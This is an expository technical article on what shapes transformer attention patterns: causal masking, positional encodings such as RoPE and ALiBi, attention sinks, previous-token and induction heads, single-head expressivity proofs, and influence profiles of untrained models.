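# Separating architectural constraints from task-dependent behaviour in transformer attention patterns

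## What can make an attention pattern the way it is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Information passes between tokens only through attention, which gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the text. The table of these weights is called the *attention pattern*, and its row $i$ contains the weights used in token $i$'s average.

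Some attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) put most of their weight on the first token of almost any text, and others put it on the token just before the current one. An attention pattern therefore only partly reflects what the model does with a particular text. Some of its features would appear with any text, including some that would appear however the model was trained. Telling these apart requires knowing what the architecture fixes before training.

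### From queries and keys to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the basic computation. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In a language model that works from left to right, the head then computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

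The *attention logit* $a_{ij}$ measures how well one token's query matches another's key. It is their dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns the logits into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and the output $y_i$ is the weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the divisor, the logits' variance would grow with $d_k$, and large logits could push nearly all the weight onto one token early in training, leaving gradients poorly scaled.

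Suppose the third token of a text has logits 2, 0 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the weights the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 gives weights of about 0.94, 0.02 and 0.05, so the other two tokens lose weight even though their logits haven't changed.

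The sums stop at $i$ because of the *causal mask*, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask adds minus infinity to the logit of every later token, which makes its weight exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of that token's odd behaviour to this fact.

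Softmax makes every row of attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position still has to put its weight somewhere.

A *residual connection* then adds the head's output, multiplied by one more learned matrix, to the token's existing vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a running stream that each head reads from and writes to. The feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every token separately, writes to the same stream. By layer ten, the vector at position seven therefore carries information that earlier heads brought in from other positions as well as information about the seventh token, and an attention pattern in a late layer depends on all of it.

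### How word order gets in

The dot product of a query and a key has no term for position. Without a mask or any other signal of order, a transformer treats text as a bag of words. A *positional encoding* supplies the order. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares most of the common encodings.

The original transformer used a sinusoidal encoding, which adds sine and cosine values computed from each token's position to that token's vector. Learned absolute encoding, as in GPT-3, instead adds a trained vector for each position, so it has no trained vector for positions beyond the longest one in training. T5's relative bias adds a learned number to each logit rather than changing the token vectors. The number is looked up by the distance between the two tokens, and all distances past a threshold share one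 entry. ALiBi also changes the logit, subtracting a penalty that grows linearly with distance.

RoPE, the rotary encoding in the Llama and Gemma models, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the resulting logit (leaving out the divisor) as

$$a_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i} k_j ,$$

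where $R$ rotates successive pairs of coordinates at different speeds, from one radian per token down to roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian in the standard setting. The two rotations combine so that only the distance $j-i$ remains.

A NoPE model has no explicit positional encoding. It can still learn token order if it has a causal mask, because each position has a different number of predecessors.

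### Sinks, previous-token heads and induction heads

An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention whatever its content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink when the first token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3. On 64-token stretches of ordinary text, 99% of the heads in the LLaMA3-8B base model exceeded this threshold. Sinks also occur in vision and multimodal transformers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

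A *previous-token head* puts nearly all its weight one place back. Barbero and colleagues show one in the first layer of Gemma 7B.

An *induction head* continues repetitions. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and "Ada" has just come up again, the head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes how this takes two heads in sequence. First, a previous-token head adds information to the vector at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches the key computed from that information. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) checked this connection in GPT-2 small and found that, for each of three induction heads, the best match among all earlier heads was the main previous-token head.

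### Five sources of a pattern

An *architectural constraint* is a property that holds for every setting of the model's weights. Examples are zero attention to later tokens and attention rows that sum to 1. Finding these properties in a trained model is not evidence about what the model learned.

An *architectural tendency* is something the architecture makes likely, at random weights or after training, but which some weights can override. ALiBi involves both a constraint and a tendency. The head subtracts a distance penalty from every logit whatever the model's weights are, so the penalty is a constraint. Heavier attention to recent tokens is only a tendency, because a strong enough match between query and key can outweigh the penalty.

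Sinks are also a tendency, though a strong one. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from scratch and saw sinks appear only after one to two thousand steps, so the softmax alone does not force them. When they replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one, sinks nearly disappeared. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that, on a task where the model must output nothing until a trigger appears, any sufficiently accurate one-layer softmax model must have a sink. Weights that fail the task can avoid the sink, so the softmax and the task force it together.

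A *fixed learned pattern* comes from training but stays nearly the same across inputs. A *content-dependent pattern*, such as an induction head's, changes with the tokens in the input. A *task-dependent pattern* changes with the task the model is given or trained on, after controlling for text and positions.

Ran-Milo reproduces an example, from earlier work by Guo and colleagues, of a head in Llama 2-7B with varied patterns on computer code and a plain sink on Wikipedia text. On this evidence the pattern is content-dependent. The head may look specialised for programming tasks, but the example doesn't establish whether its pattern is also task-dependent, because code and encyclopedia articles consist of different tokens and nobody gave the model a different instruction.

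Architecture and task are not enough as categories, because some attention patterns are learned in training but stay nearly fixed across texts. The previous-token head is an example. Li followed two public Pythia models through their saved training checkpoints. In both, the head that would become the main previous-token head scored 0.01 for that behaviour before training, 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000, out of 143,000 steps. Li could not reliably identify this head before training from the structure of its query and key matrices. Someone who only varied the text would call the pattern architectural because it hardly changes, while someone who only compared the model before and after training might attribute it to the task. The pattern is also very general, since strong previous-token heads arise under learned absolute encodings, ALiBi and RoPE.

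The architecture still affects how training builds such a head. Li found that the strongest ones rely on rotation under RoPE but look more like content-matching heads under learned absolute encodings, which is consistent with a solution that matches neighbouring position vectors. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with no positional encoding cannot reliably produce the pattern.

A positional attention pattern can be learned rather than fixed by the architecture, as in the previous-token head. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define a *positional head* as one whose logits stay at the same places when the earlier tokens swap positions, and a *symbolic head* as one whose logits move with the tokens. These terms describe whether a pattern follows positions or tokens, but don't specify its origin.

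The five labels apply to properties of an attention pattern, and one head can have several of these properties. For example, Gemma 7B has a head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. Its pattern depends on both position and content, uses the first token as a sink, and gives later tokens zero attention because of the causal mask.

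### What an experiment can vary

Each of the following variations assumes that the experimenter holds the other factors constant, which is often the hard part.

| What varies | What a change in the pattern can expose | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with retraining | Constraints and tendencies | Whether the component acts directly or by changing what the model learns |
| Random seed | Accidents of a single training run | Whether stable patterns come from the architecture or the data |
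| Training data | Learned patterns, and tendencies that need suitable data | Whether another architecture would learn the same |
| Input tokens | Content-dependence | Why the unchanged part stays the same |
| Positions | Whether the pattern follows places or tokens | Whether that behaviour is built in or learned |
| Task, with the same text | Task-dependence | Whether the change affects the answer |

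The random seed can affect attention patterns too, but it tends to be the most neglected factor. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how far the patterns of a NoPE model were from those of models with other positional encodings, and from those of a second NoPE model with a different seed. Without that second comparison, they couldn't have told whether a difference between encodings was larger than the difference between any two training runs.

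A pattern that does *not* change is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens and still found sinks in 91% of heads. This shows that the sinks don't need meaningful text, but a constraint, a tendency and a fixed learned pattern could all produce the same result. Ruling out a constraint required the training checkpoints. The time of measurement also matters, because *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes heads that begin as induction heads and gradually take on another role. A "fixed learned pattern" is therefore one that is fixed across inputs at one point in training.

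### Attention weight and influence

A token with a large attention weight can have a small effect on the head's output, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which differ in length. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a token whose value vector has length 1, the second token contributes 2.5 times as much to the output.

This is close to what happens at sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that, across five open-weight models, the sink's value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than an ordinary one. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that, in models that process both images and text and use full attention in every layer, sinks inside the image received 29% to 77% of the attention going to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the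 output's size. Gemma-4 is an exception. Some of its layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens and cannot reach the sink in the text. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changes the output's direction considerably.

Direction matters along with length, because values that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all this in one measure,

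$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j),$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the head's output matrix and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$. The contributions to a given output sum to one, but single ones can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight by itself explained 8% of the variance in the first token's contributions and 45% for the other tokens. Multiplying the weight by the cosine raised the second figure to 83%.

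Researchers disagree somewhat about whether sinks do anything. Gu and colleagues conclude that a sink stores surplus attention without contributing to the values. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that Llama-3.1-8B's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the first token's value. They argue that this value, which points slightly against the others, cancels the drift from many small weights. Gu and colleagues also trained models with a built-in sink whose value was zero, and these predicted text as well as ordinary models. Both views may be right, since a model can evidently learn to do without the sink's value, but one trained with it may come to depend on it.

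An attention pattern describes one layer, so no single pattern shows how strongly each input position affects the model's final output through every layer and residual connection. Researchers estimate this *influence profile* by other means, such as removing a token and recording the change in the prediction, or computing the gradient of the prediction with respect to the token's vector. The pattern and the profile can differ even without any learning. For example, in a two-layer model with three input tokens and one head per layer, each head might spread its weight evenly over the tokens the causal mask allows. The third token then gives each token a weight of one third in both layers. Ignoring values and residual connections, 61% of what reaches the third token after two layers comes from the first token and 11% from its own starting vector, because the first layer has already mixed the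 first token into every later position.

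## What can be proved about a single attention head

A proof about attention can cover every setting of a model's parameters, which no experiment on a trained model can do. The proofs for a single head are short enough to follow in full, and they distinguish patterns that a component makes impossible from those it only makes harder to produce.

### Forbidden and expensive attention

The causal mask and ALiBi both work by adding a number to the attention logit. No match between query and key can make up for the mask's minus infinity, but ALiBi's number is finite. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, give each head a slope $m$ and use the logit

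$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j), \qquad j \le i .$$

In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With slope 1/2, a key ten places back loses 5 from its logit, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, relative to the key at the query's own position. An extra 5 in the key's content logit (the part computed from the query and key) cancels this penalty. With slope 1/256, the same key loses only 0.04 and keeps 96% of its relative weight. A key in that head has to be 1,280 places back to lose 5.

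A trained head's content logits can overcome the distance penalty only up to some distance. Suppose they never differ by more than 20 between two keys. With slope 1/2, no key more than 40 places back can then outweigh the query's own position. So "this head favours nearby tokens" is true of any particular head with bounded logits once the distances are long enough, although it is false as a claim about every possible setting of the parameters.

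Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but those models did worse on texts longer than the training ones, so the slopes stayed fixed. With T5's learned bias, the architecture guarantees only that pairs of tokens at the same distance get the same number.

*Stable, Fast and Accurate* (2021) proves that, without a mask, a head with a relative bias can produce attention patterns that no plain dot-product head can, once the number of tokens $n$ exceeds $d+1$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The table of plain logits is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. The logarithms of the softmax weights equal the logits minus one constant per row, so their rank is at most $d+1$. A table of biases that depend on distance can have rank $n$.

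### Why repeated tokens defeat a NoPE head

Barbero and colleagues ask whether a head can learn a previous-token pattern, or a diagonal pattern in which every token attends to itself. They count a pattern as learnable only if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any maximum length, some setting of the parameters puts more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight on the right token at every position.

A NoPE head working directly on token vectors fails this on a text as short as an opening marker followed by "very very". Both copies of "very" have the same vector and therefore the same key, so any query gives them the same logit. At the third position,

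$$\alpha_{3,2} = \alpha_{3,3} = \frac{1}{2 + e^{\,a_{3,1}-a_{3,3}}} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The previous-token pattern needs nearly all the weight on the first "very", and the diagonal pattern needs it on the second. The head cannot produce either pattern. With ten copies of the word, no copy can get more than a tenth of the weight.

A counterexample to the previous-token pattern doesn't need a repeated token. The query at "man" is the same in "dog bites man" and "bites dog man", and so are the keys of the other two words. A NoPE head that gives more weight to "bites" than to "dog" in the first order will therefore do the same in the second, where "dog" is the previous word. The diagonal pattern can be ruled out only with a repeated token, because a NoPE head can match each word to its own key as long as no word occurs twice.

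### What rotation adds

RoPE gets around this with its rotations of the query and the key. A rotation's transpose undoes it, so the logit becomes

$$(R^{i} q)^{\top}(R^{j} k) = q^{\top}(R^{i})^{\top}R^{j}k = q^{\top}R^{\,j-i}k .$$

For a fixed query and key, the logit depends on position only through the distance $i-j$. A query at position 7 and a key at position 5 give the same logit as the same two vectors at positions 1,007 and 1,005.

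This property applies only to the logit. The attention weight also depends on how many other tokens the softmax includes. With equal logits everywhere, the token two places back gets 1/7 of the weight at position 7 and 1/1,007 at position 1,007. The property also assumes fixed $q$ and $k$. In later layers, these vectors may carry information about absolute position, which earlier layers can extract from the causal mask.

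Unlike ALiBi, RoPE imposes no general penalty for distance, although its inventors gave the decay of attention with distance as a reason for the design. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any non-zero query and any distance $r$, there is a key for which the logit is largest at exactly that distance. They also show that if the queries and keys are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the expected logit is zero at every distance. The decay appears when the query and key are aligned before rotation, for example when both consist entirely of ones.

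To build a previous-token head, they give every token the same query $\psi$ and the same key $R\psi$, which is $\psi$ turned by one step. The parameters can do this if all token vectors share some component for the head to read. For one pair of coordinates that turns by $g$ radians per token, the logit is

$$a_{ij} = \lVert\psi\rVert^2 \cos\big((j-i+1)\,g\big),$$

which is largest at $j=i-1$. The repeated "very" is no longer a problem, because the head ignores what the tokens are.

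Suppose $g=1$ and $\lVert\psi\rVert^2=10$. At the fifth position of a text, the previous token has a logit of 10, while the current token and the one two places back have 5.4 each, so the previous token gets 98% of the weight. In a longer text, the token seven places back is six radians out of line, which is almost a full turn. Its logit is therefore 9.6, and it gets about two thirds as much weight as the previous token. Making $\psi$ longer widens the gap, as does adding a second pair of coordinates that rotates at a different speed. If the second pair rotates at half a radian per token, the token seven places back is three radians out of line in that pair, close to the worst possible mismatch.

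Barbero and colleagues fix the maximum length first and then choose the parameters. The order matters, because with a single turning pair the near-misses get closer as the text grows. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, work out how far one such head is guaranteed to reach when the computer stores numbers with limited precision. Let $f$ be a logit gap so large that $e^{-f}$ rounds to zero. Leaving aside rounding in the logits themselves, the head puts a weight of exactly 1 on its target up to length $L$ if

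$$\lVert\psi\rVert^2\Big(1-\max_{1\le n\le L}\cos(gn)\Big) \ge f .$$

For every length, some combination of speed, scale and precision meets this condition.

Slow pairs are of little use for telling neighbouring tokens apart, because moving a key by one token changes the logit too little. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) calls this difficulty positional insensitivity. If a pair rotates by one ten-thousandth of a radian per token, moving the key by one token changes the pair's contribution to the logit by at most one ten-thousandth of the product of the query's and key's lengths.

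Rotation makes it harder for a head to find tokens by their content. Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head with only one rotated pair of coordinates cannot reliably keep nearly all its weight on a chosen token in a long enough text, because moving tokens to suitable distances can always make the right match score poorly or a wrong one score well. A NoPE head avoids this problem because its logit for a given query and key doesn't depend on their positions. Real heads have many pairs of coordinates, so for them the proof suggests a difficulty more than a strict limit.

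### What stacked layers can recover

Barbero and colleagues stress that the result against NoPE applies to a head in isolation. The two copies of "very" have identical keys only if no earlier layer has made their vectors different. Kazemnejad and colleagues show how a first layer can make them different using the causal mask and the opening marker.

One head in that layer gives all tokens the same key, so at position $t$ each visible token gets a weight of $1/t$. Its value matrix returns 1 for the opening marker and 0 for everything else, so the head's output is $1/t$. The feed-forward network can turn this into $t$, so that each token's vector contains its position. A head in the next layer can then use a query at position $t$ that begins $(1,-t)$ and a key at position $i$ that begins $(i,1)$. These coordinates add $i-t$ to the dot product, a distance penalty much like ALiBi's with a slope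 of 1.

That penalty favours the current token over the previous one. But if the feed-forward network also writes the square of the position, a head can compute $2i(t-1)-i^2$, which is largest at $i=t-1$. Two layers without positional encoding can therefore implement a previous-token head. Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, found a similar gain from a second layer on other problems. With ReLU attention in place of softmax, one layer could memorise sequences, but a second was needed to look up an answer in the text.

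Precision also limits the NoPE construction. At position 1,000, the signals for neighbouring positions, 1/1,000 and 1/1,001, differ by about one millionth. Barbero and colleagues see a practical weakness in the proof's reliance on a feed-forward network that can approximate any function. A more basic obstacle, described in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), is that softmax with a fixed number of digits can return only a bounded number of non-zero weights, so evenly spread attention rounds to zero when the sequence is long enough.

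The same paper describes exactly what NoPE stacks of any depth can do at fixed precision on texts of unlimited length, a result that Jerad and colleagues build on. These stacks can check whether a symbol occurred earlier, but they have no operation for stepping back one place. They cannot even decide at every length whether a string ends in the letter *a*. When text length is capped, the impossibility holds for a single head, but not necessarily for a stack.

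### When a sink is unavoidable

Attention sinks need a different kind of argument, because no component of the architecture determines which token receives the surplus weight. Ran-Milo makes such an argument by fixing the task. Each text starts with an opening marker, and one later token, at a random position, has a trigger flag. All tokens except the marker also contain random numbers as content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the token vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger's. At every other position it must output the zero vector.

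The model is a single softmax head with no residual connection, feed-forward network or positional encoding. The theorem applies to a fixed text length, vector size and content distribution. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that if a model's worst error is below $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the texts, it puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the opening marker at all non-trigger positions.

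The proof starts with the marker, which can attend only to itself. The correct output there is zero, so the marker's value vector (after the output matrix) has a length of at most $\eta$. Next, consider the marker followed by one ordinary token. The output at that token must also be close to zero, and the marker's value is too small to cancel much of the token's. The token's weight on itself times the length of its value is therefore at most $2\eta$. Adding more keys in a longer text can only lower this weight, so the bound still holds. A similar argument with three tokens gives a bound of $4\eta$ on the same product when the weight comes from a later token.

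Suppose the values of ordinary tokens have length 1 and the permitted error is 0.01. An ordinary token in third place, after the marker and another ordinary token, can place at most 0.02 of its attention on itself and 0.04 on the token before it, so at least 0.94 must go to the marker.

The head cannot make attention to ordinary tokens harmless by shrinking the values of a sizeable share of them, because it has one value matrix for all positions and needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. If it did shrink them, two of the tokens would differ clearly in one content coordinate and still have almost the same, near-zero value. Ran-Milo puts each of these two tokens in turn just before the trigger. The correct outputs for the two texts differ by half the difference between the tokens, but the model's outputs can differ noticeably only along the direction of the trigger token's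 value. Ran-Milo chooses a content coordinate that does not lie along that direction, so the model's output must be wrong for at least one of the texts.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds a related lemma that a head with all its weight on a sink leaves the residual stream exactly unchanged only if the sink's value vector is zero. This is consistent with the small norms of sink value vectors in open-weight models, but a small norm alone doesn't show that the head stays inactive until a trigger appears.

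### The same task without a sink

Ran-Milo then solves the task exactly with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to one. Let $\tau_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $u_k$ be 0 for the opening marker and 1 for every other token. The weights are

$$\alpha_{ik} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\tau_i u_k)}{i-1}, \qquad i \ge 2, \; k \le i .$$

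If the trigger is the fourth token, its weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which give the required average. At every other position $\tau_i$ is zero, so the weights and the output are all zero, and no token has to absorb unused attention.

Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always add up to at least some positive constant and in which an extra key never increases the weight on an existing one. The task matters just as much. If the model had to output the running average at every position, a softmax head could give equal logits to all tokens except the marker and a very low one to the marker, and only the marker itself would attend to the marker. The need for a sink therefore comes from the architecture and the task together rather than from softmax alone.

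The number of heads is also part of the architecture. With two softmax heads in the layer, the non-trigger positions do not need a sink. Both heads can average all tokens except the marker, with the second head's output given the opposite sign so that the two cancel. At the trigger, the second head instead attends to the marker, whose value can be zero, leaving only the first head's average. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes one head per layer. Ran-Milo's result for deeper models makes the same assumption and is weaker, since it shows only that some non-trigger position must have a sink in at least one layer.

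Yet when Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers and two heads per layer on the task, all four heads developed strong sinks, even though heads could apparently have cancelled each other's outputs. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the marker.

### Possible parameters and trained ones

An existence proof only establishes that suitable parameters exist, and training may never reach them. For example, Jerad and colleagues prove that transformers can recognise exactly the same sets of strings with a rotary encoding as with a sinusoidal one, if both encodings repeat after a whole number of tokens. They then trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. One task was to recognise strings of even length and another to recognise repetitions of "ab". On both, the best model with the repeating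 rotary encoding made no mistakes, while the best one with the repeating sinusoidal encoding was right half the time.

Impossibility proofs can understate how well a model works in practice, because a model that fails at some length may still do well at the lengths people use. By the fixed-precision result, no NoPE transformer can recognise repetitions of "ab" at every length. The best one that Jerad and colleagues trained still classified 96% of the longer test strings correctly, though it was error-free only up to length 96.

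Inspection of a trained model supports the theory for the previous-token head. Two first-layer heads in Gemma 7B make unusual use of RoPE's fastest-turning coordinates. One is a previous-token head and the other is a diagonal head, in which each token attends to itself. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma's positional heads closely resemble their construction. Most of the model's queries and keys instead rely on the slowest coordinates, which the existence proof does not predict. The proof also does not explain what a diagonal head is for, given that the residual connection already carries each token's own vector forward. Barbero and colleagues leave that question open and suggest that the pattern may be a training "bug".

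## Measurements on untrained transformers

Existence proofs use parameters chosen by hand, whereas training starts from random ones, usually small numbers drawn from a normal distribution. An untrained transformer has learned nothing from text or any task, so any regularity in its attention must come from the architecture, the scale of the random parameters, or chance in the particular draw.

An untrained transformer's behaviour can depend a good deal on its random seed. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and recorded which next token it predicted as most likely. With one seed, one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 ranked first for 6.35% of the 1,024-token sequences. With another seed, a different token ranked first for 10.2%. The preference begins in the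 feed-forward networks, and attention amplifies it. A pattern in one untrained model may therefore result from its seed, so only patterns that recur across seeds are candidates for architectural constraints or tendencies.

### Nearly even attention

In an untrained head, the query and key matrices are independent of each other, so no key is expected to match a given query better than any other. The logits scatter around zero, and the token at position $i$ gives each of the $i$ tokens it can attend to a weight of about $1/i$.

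How close the weights come to $1/i$ depends on the scale of the initial parameters. Suppose normalisation gives every token vector of $d$ coordinates a squared length of $d$, and the entries of the query and key matrices have standard deviation $\sigma$. The logits then have a standard deviation of about $d\sigma^2$. With $d=384$ and $\sigma=0.02$, this is about 0.15, so a key whose logit is one standard deviation above average gets about 17% more weight than a key with an average logit. With $\sigma=0.2$, the logits' standard deviation is about 15, and most heads would put nearly all their weight on a single arbitrary token.

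Li and colleagues attribute the small logits to small starting parameters. This explanation is better than the one in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), which attributes them to wide heads, because the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ already cancels the effect of a head's width.

RoPE does not change an untrained transformer's attention pattern on average. Chowdhury points out that an untrained key has no preferred direction, so rotating it produces a vector with the same distribution. Across seeds, the logit therefore has the same distribution at every distance, although the rotation still changes individual logits in any one head. ALiBi's distance penalty, by contrast, applies even before training. With slope 1/2 and content logits of zero, a token far into a text places 39% of its attention weight on itself.

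### How even attention produces uneven influence

When several layers of even attention are stacked, early tokens gain influence at the expense of later ones. For four tokens, even causal attention is the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which mathematicians call a Cesàro matrix. Leaving out values and residual connections, the last token's influence profile after two layers is the bottom row of $M^2$. In the second layer, the last token averages four vectors. The first of these consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is one third token 1 and the fourth is one quarter. Token 1 therefore has an influence of $(1+1/2+1/3+1/4)/4 = 0.521$. The other three have 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063.

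The residual connection lets each token keep part of its own vector. If every layer mixes the old vector and the attention output equally, the matrix for one layer is $(I+M)/2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. After two layers, the influence weights are 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the two in the middle, which gives a U shape.

This U disappears after a few layers. After five such layers, the weights are 0.588, 0.208, 0.109 and 0.095, so the last token has the least influence. Whether influence rises again at the last token depends on the number of layers and how strongly each one mixes the tokens.

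Chowdhury derives the profile for any number of tokens $L$ and layers $H$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, so that $N=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M$. A route from an input token to the output passes through attention in $r$ of the layers and through the residual connection in the rest, which gives

$$(N^H)_{L,j} = \sum_{r=0}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}(M^r)_{L,j},$$

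$$(M^r)_{L,j} = \binom{L-1}{j-1}\sum_{k=0}^{L-j}\frac{(-1)^k}{(j+k)^r}\binom{L-j}{k}.$$

For the third of four tokens and $r=2$, the second formula gives $3\,(1/9-1/16)=0.146$, as above.

For long texts, the position can be written as a fraction $x=j/L$. The last token then keeps a lump of influence equal to $(1-\alpha)^H$, and the rest spreads over the text with density

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

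A density of 1 means that every token has an equal share. With two or more layers, the density grows without limit towards the start of the text.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks like $1/(H-1)!$. That is true without residual connections, where only the term $r=H$ remains. In a 24-layer model, the density halfway through the text would be below $10^{-25}$. With residual connections, the middle keeps some influence through routes that use attention only a few times. If $\alpha=0.1$, the density halfway through is 0.46, about half an equal share, and the last token has 8% of the total influence. If $\alpha=0.5$, the last token has less than one ten-millionth. The formula therefore implies that the causal mask robustly produces the early rise, but the size of the late rise depends on $\alpha$, which depends on the scale of the starting parameters.

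### Profiles of real models before and after training

Chowdhury measured the influence profile of a randomly initialised Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model with RoPE, on 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury summed the model's scores for all possible next tokens and defined each input token's influence as the length of the gradient of this sum with respect to the token's vector. The profile was U-shaped, and its rank correlation with the formula was 0.99. Removing RoPE hardly changed the ranking of positions (the correlation between the two versions was 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 Small and Medium also had U-shaped profiles, although they use learned absolute encodings, which the argument about rotation does not cover.

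A rank correlation is a lenient test, because it ignores the valley's depth and $\alpha$ is fitted. The highest point of the untrained profile was about 100 times the lowest, far short of the factor of $10^{22}$ that $1/(H-1)!$ would suggest.

Chowdhury compared the untrained and pretrained Qwen2-0.5B by averaging each model's profile over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. After pretraining, both ends of the text were still influential, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence had grown to about 1,000. The late rise had widened from the last token to the final 10% to 15% of the text, and sharp spikes had appeared. To find out what caused the spikes, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without a separator. The pretrained model's spikes lined up with the joins, while the untrained model's profile stayed smooth, so the spikes are a learned response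 to content.

This measure, which is based on the sum of the output scores, suits the untrained model better than the trained one. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the sum by itself has no effect on the prediction. This matters little in an untrained model, because the directions in its output are largely interchangeable. In a trained model, a token could change the sum without affecting the prediction, or affect the prediction without changing the sum.

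The paper's title refers to "lost in the middle", the finding that language models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from its ends. Chowdhury did not test retrieval and does not claim that gradient length measures retrieval accuracy.

### Collapse onto the first token

The early rise does not require attention to be spread evenly. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a causal network made only of single-head attention layers, without residual connections, the influence of every token but the first shrinks to zero as depth grows. The theorem covers both trained and random parameters, provided that the query and key matrices and the product of the value matrices stay bounded in size.

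These limits keep every logit within a fixed range, so each visible token gets a weight of at least some $\varepsilon>0$ in every layer. As we trace influence on the last token's output back towards the input, at least a fraction $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the combined influence of token $j$ and later tokens passes to tokens before $j$ at each layer. The causal mask prevents it from returning, so after $t$ further layers the influence of token $j$ is at most a constant times $(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$.

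A sliding window, which limits each token to a few predecessors, only slows the collapse. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, the influence ends up shared among those $K$. A distance penalty competes with the mask at finite depth. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues find that with an ALiBi slope of $m$, a token $x$ places back has influence

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

after $t+1$ layers. The binomial coefficient counts the routes between the two tokens. The peak is near $x=t/(e^m-1)$, which in a 24-layer model is about 35 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 and about 5,900 for a slope of 1/256.

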